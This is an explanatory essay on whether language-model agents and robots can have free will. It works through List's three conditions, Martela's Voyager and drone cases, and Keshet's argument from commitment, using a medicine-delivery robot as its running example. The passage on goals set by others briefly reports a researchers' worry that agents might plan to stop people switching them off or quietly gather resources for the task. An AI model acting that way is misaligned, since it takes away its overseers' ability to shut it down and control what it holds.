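# Free will and control over the future in AI agents and robots

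## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Free will is an agent's capacity to choose among courses of action and to control which one it takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) starts its history of the idea with Plato and Aristotle. Most of that history is about whether God or the laws of nature leave people any such control, and whether anyone deserves blame without it. Artificial intelligence came into the discussion late. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List found plenty of work on whether AI systems could be conscious or act morally, but very little on whether they could have free will.

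The question has become more practical because language models, the programs behind chatbots, now run inside agents that carry out tasks over many steps, and some of those agents control robots. Such an agent has to predict what will happen if it does one thing rather than another, including its own behaviour.

### One robot, four questions

Suppose a language model does the planning for a household robot that is carrying medicine from the front door to a bedroom at the far end of the house. The robot's battery is at 12 percent. Reaching the bedroom will use 5 percent, and getting from there to the charger will use another 8. The charger is close to where the robot is now. The robot can deliver the medicine first and run out of power on the way to the charger, or it can recharge first and deliver the medicine an hour late. The model works through both plans and sends the robot to the charger.

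The question is whether the delivery robot chose. In the everyday sense, two routes were open and something inside the robot settled on one. But a cheap robot vacuum also drives back to its dock when its battery falls below a fixed threshold, and few people would call that a choice. Any difference between the two machines has to do with whether the delivery robot really could have gone on, and whether what it did depended on its goals and beliefs.

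Whether the robot controlled the outcome is a separate question. In this report, an agent has control over outcomes if it chooses actions because of the future states it predicts they will bring about. The delivery robot has this control if it turned back because it predicted that going on would leave it in the corridor. The vacuum lacks it because it predicts nothing and relies on a number that an engineer chose years ago, based on the engineer's own forecast.

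The second ability is control over the robot's own continuation and goals, meaning a say in whether it keeps running, what it remembers and which goals its makers train into it. Recharging looks a bit like self-preservation because it keeps the robot running until the evening, but the owner can still switch it off tonight. The manufacturer can clear its memory, replace its model, or retrain the existing one to give less weight to being on time. The robot may have no say in any of this, however well it manages its battery. "Control over the future" naturally describes both abilities, so it is easy to present evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

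Finally, suppose the patient needed the dose within the hour. Is the robot morally responsible? An agent is morally responsible if it is a proper target of praise, blame or demands for justification. List treats free will as necessary for this but not sufficient, because great apes plausibly choose and control what they do but largely lack the moral understanding that blame presupposes. Some philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead define free will as the strongest kind of control that moral responsibility requires, whatever that turns out to be. An author who denies that robots have free will may therefore mean only that it would be silly to blame one.

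### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system and its laws fix everything it does next. Philosophers usually apply it to the whole world, because a smaller system can be affected from outside. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Mary looks up at night, notices a bright blue star, and decides to stay outside a little longer. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix that decision, because the starlight had not yet reached it. Outside events also affect robots. Given the same program, memory and inputs, a robot's computer will produce the same output, hardware faults aside, so its software comes close to being deterministic. But the computer's state at noon does not fix where the robot will be five minutes later, since a child may shut a door in the meantime.

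Determinism differs from both predictability and fatalism. A chaotic system can follow strict laws and still be impossible for any forecaster with finite powers to predict, and parts of a world without strict laws could be very predictable. Fatalism is the view that some events will happen no matter what anyone does. If the robot were fated to run out of power in the corridor, its planning would make no difference, but if it is merely deterministic, it reaches the charger because of its planning.

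The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) separates two worries about how determinism threatens free will. One is that, given the past and the laws of nature, only one future is possible, so nobody could ever have done otherwise. The other is that conditions sufficient for a person's act were in place before she was born, so she is not its ultimate source. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is a short version of the first worry. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor those events are up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. For a robot, the past events in question can be as recent as a training run last year or an instruction this morning.

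**Compatibilism** is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Classical compatibilists, including Hobbes and Hume, held that "she could have done otherwise" means only that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. The robot passes this test, because if its plan had included going on to the bedroom, it would have gone there. But the test is too easy to pass. Consider Luke, an agoraphobic who cannot bring himself to choose to go outside. He would go out if he chose to, yet he is not able to. Cases like this have led most philosophers to reject the simple analysis. Compatibilists since then have mostly taken one of two approaches. Some, following Harry Frankfurt, argue that the freedom that matters does not require alternatives. Others, including List, keep the requirement and look for a sense of "alternative" that is compatible with determinism.

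**Libertarianism** about free will (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that people have free will and that free will requires determinism to be false. Its difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, is that even if determinism would rule out free will, it is far from obvious how indeterminism would help.

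**Free-will scepticism** is the view that nobody has free will, or at least not the kind that would make anyone deserve blame. Hard determinists hold it because they think determinism is true and rules out free will. Few philosophers defend hard determinism today, partly because quantum mechanics has made universal determinism doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), successors to it are now more common, such as Derk Pereboom's hard incompatibilism, the view that neither determinism nor chance gives people the control they would need. Pereboom rejects "basic desert", the idea that a person deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, regardless of any good the blame might do. He keeps a milder form of responsibility called answerability, under which it is still reasonable to ask people why they did something,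 and to press them if the answer is bad, because doing so protects others and can change how they act. So a sceptic could consistently demand reasons from the delivery robot, if it can give and revise them, while denying that it deserves anything.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers about free will in 2020. Of the 1,758 who answered the question, 59.2 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 percent libertarianism and 11.2 percent no free will, according to PhilPapers' *Free will*. Most of the others were undecided, held some other view or found the question too unclear. The split has changed little since 2009. In the narrower group used for comparison, compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 percent, while both rivals fell slightly. Only about a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the percentages are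 probably not accurate to the decimal.

For a compatibilist, then, running on deterministic software does not by itself rule out a robot having free will. This does not show that most philosophers believe a robot could have free will, because the question did not mention machines and a compatibilist may think that robots lack free will for other reasons.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

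p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator picks. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Whole paragraphs come out this way, one token at a time. The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that its developers adjusted during training, first on large amounts of text and then usually on examples and tasks that reward useful answers.

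The draw is called sampling. Suppose the next token in the robot's plan names its next step, and the only candidates are "recharge", with a score of 2, and "deliver", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the robot recharges with probability 0.73. At 0.5 the probability is 0.88, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. So the same robot in the same corridor may act differently on different runs.

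This randomness leaves little room for freedom. The random numbers normally come from a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed, and with the same seed and exactly the same arithmetic the model writes the same plan again. A builder could use a physical source of true chance instead. The robot's behaviour would then no longer follow from its past, which is what libertarians ask for, but the argument from luck in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* would apply to it directly. If prior events leave open which act will follow, then which one does follow seems to be a matter of luck and not up to the agent. If the draw had come out as "deliver", the robot would have headed for the bedroom with the same goals, battery reading and prior reasoning. Some libertarians answer that the agent herself causes the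 act, over and above her beliefs and desires, but a random-number chip doesn't supply that kind of cause.

A model that only produces text does not carry medicine anywhere. What turns it into an agent is a loop in the software around it:

1. **Observe.** The software collects the task, the battery level and a description or image of the corridor, and puts them into the model's input.
2. **Plan.** The model writes out some reasoning and names a next step.
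3. **Act.** The software reads that step as a command, such as "go to the charger", and passes it to the programs that drive the motors.
4. **Store.** The result goes into the running record, or into a file that the agent can look up later, and the loop starts again.

In most such agents the weights stay the same throughout. What changes from one round to the next is the input.

The robot uses a model of its own future when it plans. Forecasting the battery level is easy, because an ordinary program can calculate it and the language model only has to read the result. Forecasting the robot's own later decisions is harder. Recharging first is a good plan only if the robot resumes the delivery afterwards, which depends on what the language model will do in an hour, given whatever the robot's memory then contains. The robot can help make that forecast come true by leaving itself a note, such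 as "medicine still undelivered, resume at 40 percent". Predictions of this sort belong to a self-model, the part of a system's predictions that concerns its own body, abilities or future choices. They are fragile because, for example, if the manufacturer updates the software while the robot is charging, a different model will read the note and may decide differently.

A robot can produce text about the future without being guided by it. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about its dying battery because stories about robots tend to contain one. The forecast affects the decision only if a different forecast would have led to a different action.

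### Why consciousness is a separate question

A being is conscious if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. For List, free will consists of goal-directed agency, alternatives to choose from and control over the resulting action. He separates it from consciousness because an outside observer can describe and look for free will, whereas consciousness exists from the first-person point of view. He argues that neither requires the other by definition, since a being that acted just as people do but felt nothing would still make choices, while one that only underwent experiences passively would make none. Feeling free is distinct from both, since the feeling might be an illusion.

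List acknowledges that this is partly a choice of method. He prefers thin definitions that leave other questions open, and he grants that some philosophers think agency itself requires consciousness. He names the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues among the researchers who connect free will with consciousness. Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of unified causal structure in a physical system. In Tononi's view, only a system that has this structure, and so exists for itself, can truly cause its own decisions. The structure depends on how the hardware is causally organised, not on the program it runs, and an ordinary digital computer has almost none of the right kind. If he is right, the delivery robot makes no decisions, even if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's.

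The theory is heavily disputed. List's definitions do not refute it, but researchers can use them to study choice and control before there is a settled theory of consciousness.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Philosophical argument can show what a definition implies, for instance whether deterministic software rules out alternatives, but not whether a particular robot has the features the definition requires. A formal definition helps researchers check a particular robot because it replaces a word like "control" with a quantity they can calculate. That quantity may not be what people mean by control, even when the calculation is correct.

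Experiments are the best way to find out what affects a robot's behavior. An experimenter can tell the robot that its battery holds 40 percent when it holds 12, and see whether it carries on to the bedroom. If it still turns back, the low battery cited in its written reasoning was probably not the cause. If it carries on, how much that shows about free will depends on how free will is defined.

Incident records show what agents have done in ordinary use, with real permissions and real owners, where a laboratory test may be too artificial. But this evidence is messy because usually nobody can repeat the events with one thing changed, and the thousands of uneventful deliveries are poorly recorded. Surveys measure what people believe, which can help predict whom a jury would blame for the late medicine, but a robot doesn't have free will just because most respondents think it does.

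## The argument that an AI agent can make free choices

A judge who asks whether a burglar acted of his own free will does not ask whether he could have broken the laws of physics, or whether he chose the childhood that shaped him. She asks whether he knew what he was doing and could have stayed at home, or whether he was walking in his sleep. List builds his case for free will in machines on this everyday standard. On his account an AI system has free will if, and only if, it meets three conditions that a competent adult normally meets and a sleepwalker does not:

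- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals, on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it could take more than one course of action.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Earlier writers mostly reached more negative conclusions, which List attributes partly to the conditions they set. Some required internal states like a human's, and others required behaviour that nobody could predict. List applies the same three conditions to people, apes, companies and robots. He does not claim that any existing AI system meets them. To find out whether a system does, he proposes looking for the best explanation of its behaviour and checking whether that explanation must include goals, options, and intentions that steer behaviour.

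### Explanation as evidence of agency

The method comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires. Someone takes this stance when they say that the delivery robot turned back because it thought its battery was low and did not want to get stranded. Tracing the voltages through its chips would be taking a physical stance. Dennett also denied that people contain a special ingredient that machines lack. If mindless parts ruled out free will, nobody would have it, because a human body consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism.

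List accepts this but disagrees with Dennett about what a successful explanation proves. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system, which makes it sound as if agency depends on the observer. List treats the explanation's success as evidence of a capacity that the system has independently of the explanation, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not what makes them able to. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because they can explain falling bodies far better with it than without it.

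List also requires a free agent to have alternatives, which Dennett did not always do. When the authorities told Martin Luther to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, he allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett, in his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, took this as a free act by a man who could not have done anything else. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. By keeping the requirement, List avoids the complaint that compatibilists weaken the idea of free will. But he then has to show that a machine running a deterministic program has alternatives.

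### Beliefs and goals in a language model

List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as either a representation of how things should be or a ranking of possible outcomes. The delivery robot has a belief if something inside it represents the battery as being at 12 percent, and a desire if something inside it ranks delivering the medicine late above getting stranded in the corridor.

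The case for attributing mental states to people rests on what those states explain. List's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* gives the example of a passenger who asks one taxi driver for Victoria Station and another, the next day, for King's Cross, and arrives both times. A physical account would have to describe the brains of both drivers and the workings of their cars, and it might never reveal what the two rides had in common. It is much easier to say that each driver understood where the passenger wanted to go and intended to take him there, and this explanation also predicts what a third driver will do.

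A similar argument can be made about the robot. If the owner moves the charger to another room, or asks for the medicine in French, the numbers throughout the model change. But the description "it is trying to deliver the medicine without running out of battery" would still predict most of what a well-built robot does.

Critics reply that a language model only imitates the products of belief. Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to statistical patterns, and such a system may well give one user the opposite answer to the one it gives the next. List responds with an argument from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a model that learns only to predict text could still acquire beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. They regard whether language models have beliefs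 as a largely empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that tracked where places are and when events happened. Their results held up when the wording of the prompt changed.

This only partly answers the parrot objection. A unit that tracks a city's location is something like an entry on a map, which guides a journey only when somebody uses it. For the robot to believe that its battery is low, in List's sense, its representation of the battery has to affect what it does.

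### How a deterministic program can have alternatives

List's first reason for crediting such a system with alternatives is that intentional explanations already assume them. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them according to her preferences and picked one. The question is usually why she chose one party rather than another. Similarly, when a self-driving car goes through a junction where it should have stopped, engineers ask why it went through rather than stopping. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, also points out that adding or removing an option that nobody takes sometimes changes what decision theorists predict, which is hard to explain if the option was never open in any sense.

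This doesn't fully establish his conclusion. A driver may compare two mountain roads without knowing that a landslide has blocked one of them. Her comparison explains why she took the other road, even though it was the only one open. In the same way, the robot's planning could explain why it turned back even if going on to the bedroom was impossible.

So List needs another argument, which he bases on levels of description. A micro-level description of the robot's computer covers every bit in its memory, while a macro-level description covers what the robot believes, what it wants and which plans it is comparing. Many micro-states fit the same macro-state, just as many arrangements of air molecules fit the same room temperature.

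Take a toy version of the robot in an empty corridor, where nothing outside can interfere. Suppose its computer can be in only two micro-states, s₁ and s₂, which differ in nothing except the seed for the random draw. The program is deterministic, so each has exactly one successor:

s₁ → drives to the charger

s₂ → drives to the bedroom

In both s₁ and s₂, the robot believes that its battery holds 12 percent, wants to deliver the medicine and to avoid getting stranded, and is comparing the same two plans. Both therefore belong to one macro-state, M. Given s₁, the robot can only go to the charger, and given s₂, it can only go to the bedroom. Given M, it could do either.

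List's general version uses histories, each of which assigns a state to every moment. A set of laws allows some histories and excludes others. Determinism holds if any two allowed histories that agree up to a time *t* also agree afterwards. Each micro-state belongs to a macro-state, and several micro-states share the same one. Replacing every micro-state in a micro-history with its macro-state gives a macro-history. Two micro-histories that differ from the start can give macro-histories that match up to *t* and then diverge, so the same system can be deterministic at the micro-level and indeterministic at the macro-level. An action is possible for the agent at *t* if it occurs in at least one allowed macro-history that matches the actual one up to *t*.

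The mathematics is sound, but it does not settle whether an option that exists only at the macro-level is the kind that free will requires.

### Is the openness only ignorance?

An engineer who reads the seed knows where the robot will go. To her, "it could do either" may seem to mean only that other people haven't looked up the seed. List anticipates the complaint that he has merely "defined into existence" a free will that depends on the limits of our knowledge.

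Part of the complaint is mistaken, because it is a fact about the robot that s₁ and s₂ both belong to M, and this stays true after the engineer has read the seed. List adds that beliefs and desires do not appear in fundamental physics either, yet few people conclude that nobody has them. He makes the same point about unemployment, which is real even though it does not appear in quantum mechanics.

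But the same reasoning implies that a coin has alternatives too. The description "tossed hard, starting heads up" fits many exact spins, some of which end in heads and some in tails, so at that level of description the coin could land either way. "Low pressure over the coast" leaves tomorrow's weather open in the same sense. List accepts the parallel and says that his model can also illustrate how chance arises in a deterministic world, much as statistical mechanics derives probabilities from Newton's laws. The coin still has no free will on his account, because it has no beliefs or goals and so no intention that could settle how it lands.

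That deals with the coin as a counterexample, but it means that alternatives of this kind are very common, so "could have done otherwise" does not by itself describe a special power of agents. The robot's distinctiveness must come from intentional agency and causal control.

A defender of van Inwagen's Consequence Argument can ask in what sense the bedroom was open to the robot, since it did not choose its seed and cannot change what follows from it. List answers by drawing on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always carries an unspoken "in view of". A traveller in London can fly to Paris in view of the timetable, but not in view of her bank balance. Similarly, Brutus could have spared Caesar in view of his capacities as an agent, though perhaps not in view of the entire physical history of the world. List says that when judges ask whether someone could have acted otherwise,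 they have the agent's capacities in mind.

Philosophers are divided on this move. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, also defends compatibilism by arguing that the meaning of "possible" shifts with context, but calls List's agent-level version questionable. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List must accept, and derives from it that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of the agent. *Compatibilist libertarianism* argues against separating the levels with the atomic slit case, an example meant to show that physical details affect what an agent can do. The seed in the toy case raises a similar worry, which is practical for machines because an engineer can save the robot's memory and run the same moment again, as nobody can with Brutus.

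Because M leaves both routes open, List also faces the libertarians' problem of luck. He replies that an action can be possible without being rational. Luther could have recanted, but only standing firm fitted his convictions. Likewise, the robot could have gone on to the bedroom, but only recharging fitted its forecast and its goals. This reply works well for runs in which the robot recharges. But when the draw comes out as "deliver", the robot acts against its own reasoning, and some critics deny that drawing a token at random is choosing at all.

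### What makes the robot turn back

Causal control is the condition that experiments can test most directly. Many people instinctively think that the code, or the electricity, made the robot turn back, and that its "intention" had no effect. In a famous version of this argument about people, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim reasoned that if a brain state is enough to move the arm, a mental cause has nothing to add.

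List answers by defining a cause as something that makes a difference. List says that an intention is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without the intention, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. With the intention, in other similar circumstances, the agent would also have performed it.

He gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not have raised it without the intention to do so, and with that intention he would still have raised it if his chair had been slightly different or the room a little warmer.

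The delivery robot can go through the same test. Suppose an engineer runs it a hundred times under each of four conditions, always with the battery's actual charge at 12 percent. She does the same with a second robot that looks identical but has an override that drives it to the charger whenever its sensor shows less than 15 percent, whatever the language model has written. All the numbers are invented.

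| What the engineer does | Planning robot: runs ending at the charger | Robot with the override: runs ending at the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 88 | 100 |
| Tells the model that the battery holds 40 percent | 6 | 100 |
| Makes the written plan "recharge first" | 98 | 100 |
| Makes the written plan "deliver first" | 2 | 100 |

Both counterfactuals are true of the planning robot, with a few exceptions. It rarely goes to the charger without a plan to do so, and it nearly always goes when it has one. Its estimate of the battery level also affects which plan it forms. This matters more, because a robot built to follow its written plan can be expected to follow it. The second robot fails the test even though it writes well about the risk of getting stranded, and in this situation it differs from a robot vacuum only in its use of language.

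The complete micro-state of the planning robot's computer, considered as a rival cause to the robot's intention, is not the difference-maker. If that exact pattern of bits had been absent, the robot would usually still have gone to the charger, from a pattern with a different seed or a slightly darker camera image. The action depends on the intention and hardly at all on which physical state realises it, which List and Peter Menzies call realization-insensitivity.

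This is a good answer to the claim that only the lowest level causes anything, but it is less good at showing that the cause is an intention. At a level between single bits and beliefs, the robot's software has a variable that stores the next command, and changing that variable would change the action just as reliably. The vacuum's low-battery flag is similar. It passes both counterfactuals, but nobody calls it an intention. So the test for causal control only works if there are independent grounds for thinking the system has beliefs and goals.

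### Voyager and the assassin drone

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, goes further than List and argues that existing AI agents have free will. He discusses two cases in the abstract of his 2025 paper, which appears in full in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*. Voyager uses a language model to play Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build things. Spitenik is an assassin drone that Martela made up. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes it as having the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

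Martela's evidence is how such agents behave when a language model is combined with memory, planning and execution units. They set their own goals, break these into plans, and adjust their tactics in response to feedback. He infers that the only viable explanation of both agents' behaviour is that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this "functional free will". In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explained that observers judge it from the outside, and that something has free will if they must assume it makes free choices in order to understand its behaviour. He does not infer that either agent is conscious, and he sets aside "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes.

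Voyager is the better case because it is a real system. If it starts digging for iron, saying that it wants a better pickaxe is a far more useful explanation than listing multiplications. But calling this kind of explanation the "only viable" one is a strong claim, and supporting it would require testing the rivals. Perhaps we could predict Voyager's next ten minutes just as well by assuming that it does what online Minecraft guides recommend at that stage. Researchers could test this by changing the game's rules so that the usual advice no longer serves the goal, then seeing whether Voyager adapts.

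Spitenik cannot supply evidence of this kind, because it is imaginary and its author decides everything it does. The example shows only what List's conditions imply for a drone that fits the description. Martela nevertheless thinks his conclusion applies broadly to current agents built on language models. He may be right if what matters is the combination of memory, planning and execution, but one game-playing program and one imaginary drone are not much to generalise from.

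List considers Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he would drop the word "functional" and speak simply of free will. He thinks the word suggests that there is a superior, physical kind of free will that machines lack. In his view, no physical kind exists, in machines or in people, because free will exists only at the level of agents.

### Chess computers, predictable agents and prompts

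List credits a system with free will only if explaining it as a choosing agent is clearly superior to explaining it in other ways. Hardly anyone thinks a chess computer has free will, and List agrees that it has none, although it scores the legal moves and picks the best, which sounds like having goals, options and choice. One can describe the machine without mentioning choice, as a system whose states are board positions and whose rule assigns each position a unique next one. Similarly, one may say that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold, but the mechanical explanation is complete and simpler.

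The reply is more convincing for the thermostat than for the chess computer. A thermostat's rule fits in one line, but nobody could list a unique next move for every chess position. The short way to state the chess computer's rule is "make the move that scores highest", which reintroduces the goal. List half concedes this in a footnote, saying one might argue that such a rule does not really eliminate choice. He also says that agency comes in degrees, so he could allow that the chess computer has a small degree of it. Any line between the chess computer and the delivery robot would then depend on how rich their goals and options are, and he does not say where it falls.

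Another objection is that a program cannot be free if its makers can predict what it will do. List replies that his friends can predict he will order a soft drink, because he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses it. People who act for good reasons are often easy to predict. Similarly, the delivery robot's owner may know that it will recharge at 12 percent because recharging is the sensible thing to do.

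This reply has a limit, because List concedes in his earlier paper that determinism at the psychological level would undermine free will in his sense. He thinks this doesn't threaten people's free will, because upbringing, genes and similar factors only change the probabilities of what they do, but it may threaten a robot's. Suppose the operator sets the temperature so low that the highest-scoring token is always chosen, and the robot then recharges in every run, whatever the camera image and however the owner words the request. Every micro-state in M now leads to the charger, so the macro-state no longer leaves two outcomes open. Yet the explanation that the robot compared two plans and chose the better one is as good as it was before. List's two arguments for alternatives therefore lead to different conclusions about this robot. It would be odd if making a robot more dependable in this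 way took away its free will, so List would probably do better to rely on the argument from the options that the explanation mentions. He would then still have to address the case of the driver and her blocked road.

The last objection is that many AI systems do nothing until someone tells them to. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that such machines do not act on their own. He preferred to speak of "human–robot collaborations", in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. List replies that a system can have free will while it is making choices, even if it is dormant in between, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines systems that stay active for long periods, such as a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

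An agent that acts only on request still seems able to make choices. A plumber comes only when somebody calls, but still decides how to fix the leak. Nyholm's point is stronger when applied to the question of whose project the agent is carrying out. The household robot did not decide that medicine should go to the bedroom, and List's conditions do not require it to have made that decision.

### Does it matter who is explaining?

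In a draft from late 2024, List asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view an AI system as a choosing agent. By August 2025, he was asking for "good explanatory reasons" to do so, though he still mentioned indispensability. The earlier, stronger wording raises the question of who must find this view indispensable.

The robot's owner can't read its weights, so she has to think in terms of what it wants. The engineer has the logs, a saved copy of its memory and a fast computer, so she can find out what the robot will do by running the copy. If having free will meant that somebody needs the intentional stance, the robot would have free will for the owner but not for the engineer. This is a problem for "functional" free will as Martela describes it, since he ties it to what observers must assume. It is less of a problem for List, who treats explanation only as evidence, because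 two people can have different evidence about the same capacity.

The engineer's advantage is also smaller than it looks, because she can learn what the robot will do by running the copy, but not why. To find out whether the low battery mattered, she has to change the reported level and run the copy again. She is then testing how the robot's beliefs affect what it does, and she had hoped to avoid explaining its behavior by its beliefs. She and the owner are also looking for the same answer when they ask whether the robot would have gone on to the bedroom with a reading of 40 percent.

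Whether an agent has alternatives depends more on the explainer, who has to decide what belongs in the macro-state. In the toy case, the robot has only one route open to it if the engineer counts the seed as part of its state of mind, but two if she leaves the seed out as a detail of the machinery. For people, List can appeal to psychology, economics and the other social sciences, which have long explained behaviour in terms of beliefs, preferences and options without referring to the positions of single molecules. He holds that we should accept what our best sciences take to exist, including options.

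No science of AI agents yet has that kind of record. List points out that a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that perceive and act. But that definition mostly describes what engineers are trying to build, and they might fail. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique from two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, classes List's whole framework as pragmatist, and he describes his own sense of free will as pragmatic. For free will in this sense to be more than a convenient way of talking about robots, someone will have to show that explanations based on beliefs and options predict what robots do in new situations better than the alternatives.

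## Whether goals set by others can be an agent's own

The household robot worked out for itself that it should recharge before going to the bedroom, but its owner gave it the errand, and its manufacturer trained it to carry out errands and avoid running out of power. It could therefore meet all three of List's conditions while serving only other people's purposes.

Few people dispute the facts behind this complaint. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton write that people mostly set the goals of today's agents from outside. A passenger names the destination or an engineer names the coding task, and the system is free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland make a stronger claim in their book *The Emergent Mind*, quoted in Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026). They write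 that AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own" and that the goals organising their behaviour belong "largely" to the designers, who choose the training data and the rewards.

Sub-goals seem a poor basis for freedom. The robot goes to the charger so that it can deliver medicine, and it delivers medicine because the owner wants the patient to get it. Without the owner's wish, the trip to the charger would have no point. On this argument, an agent's sub-goals mean nothing apart from human goals, much as moving a bishop means nothing apart from the game of chess.

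The justification for a sub-goal may trace back to a person, but once the agent has formed the sub-goal, it guides the agent's actions whether or not anyone wants it to. Chai and Railton worry about agents that, without any owner asking, make plans to stop people switching them off or quietly channel resources to themselves because this helps with the task. So a sub-goal can belong to the agent in the sense that the agent came up with it and acts on it.

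The objection still applies to an agent's goals, even when the agent works out for itself how to achieve them. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, played better as its developers removed human input, and it found new moves, but it did not come up with the goal of winning. People did not come up with their desires for food, company or their parents' approval either, so critics of the robot need to point to something more than the outside origin of its goals.

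### Keshet's argument from commitment

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, thinks that what is missing is commitment. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues about moral responsibility first and brings in free will as something that responsibility needs. He has four premises:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. An agent can commit itself in this way only if it has intrinsic intentionality and is capable of self-attributed action.
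3. Being an agent of this kind amounts to having free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.

He concludes that transformers are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise distinguishes acts that express a stance, such as deliberately deceiving a friend, from mere events, such as hurting a friend during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver can defend the lie, apologise for it or disown it, but the person who had the seizure took no stance to defend.

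"Intentionality" in the second premise is the philosophical term for aboutness, and has no special connection with intending to do something. When a person thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought is about the dog for her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own. A person who intends to keep a promise understands that she has made a commitment, and can recognise later whether she kept it.

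Keshet's third premise is that free will consists of acting for reasons, regarding one's actions as one's own and controlling them. He does not require indeterminism. His conclusion about responsibility follows from the other three premises alone. A reader who defines free will as List does, without requiring commitment, could agree with everything Keshet says about blame and still think that a robot has free will.

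The paper's title refers to sampling, the random draw that can send the same robot to the charger on one run and to the bedroom on the next. This looks a little like choosing between them. Keshet replies that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". The draw makes the output vary, but it isn't an endorsement of either outcome. He is right, but his argument refutes only the view that the freedom lies in the draw. Someone who thinks the choice lies in the computation that made "recharge" much more probable than "deliver" can agree with him about sampling.

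He therefore also addresses reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several candidate answers. He thinks these systems typically select an answer by likelihood, consistency or some external score. A model may pick the explanation that appears most often among its candidates without understanding the others as competing reasons.

### Does a transformer lack what commitment needs?

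Keshet supports his fourth premise, the one about machines, largely by appealing to how transformers work. They learn statistical relations among tokens, and their training objective doesn't include truth or meaning. He also appeals to the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of explaining how symbols could get meaning from other symbols alone. This problem bears more directly on whether giving a machine a body would help.

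Keshet's claim that during training the model always continues from text people wrote, never from its own output, and that sampling plays no part, is too broad. It describes the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that developers commonly add afterwards, the model samples whole answers, a person or program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's own output therefore helps shape what it becomes. This falls well short of commitment, because a reward can change a habit without the model regarding the habit as its own, but Keshet cannot cite an absence of sampling in training as evidence.

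Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take a very different view of intentionality in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They argue that language models meet key conditions of all the main philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something. On informational and causal theories, a state represents what it carries information about or what causes it. On structural theories, the relations among internal states have to mirror relations in the world, as they do on a map. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever evolution or learning has given it the job of tracking.

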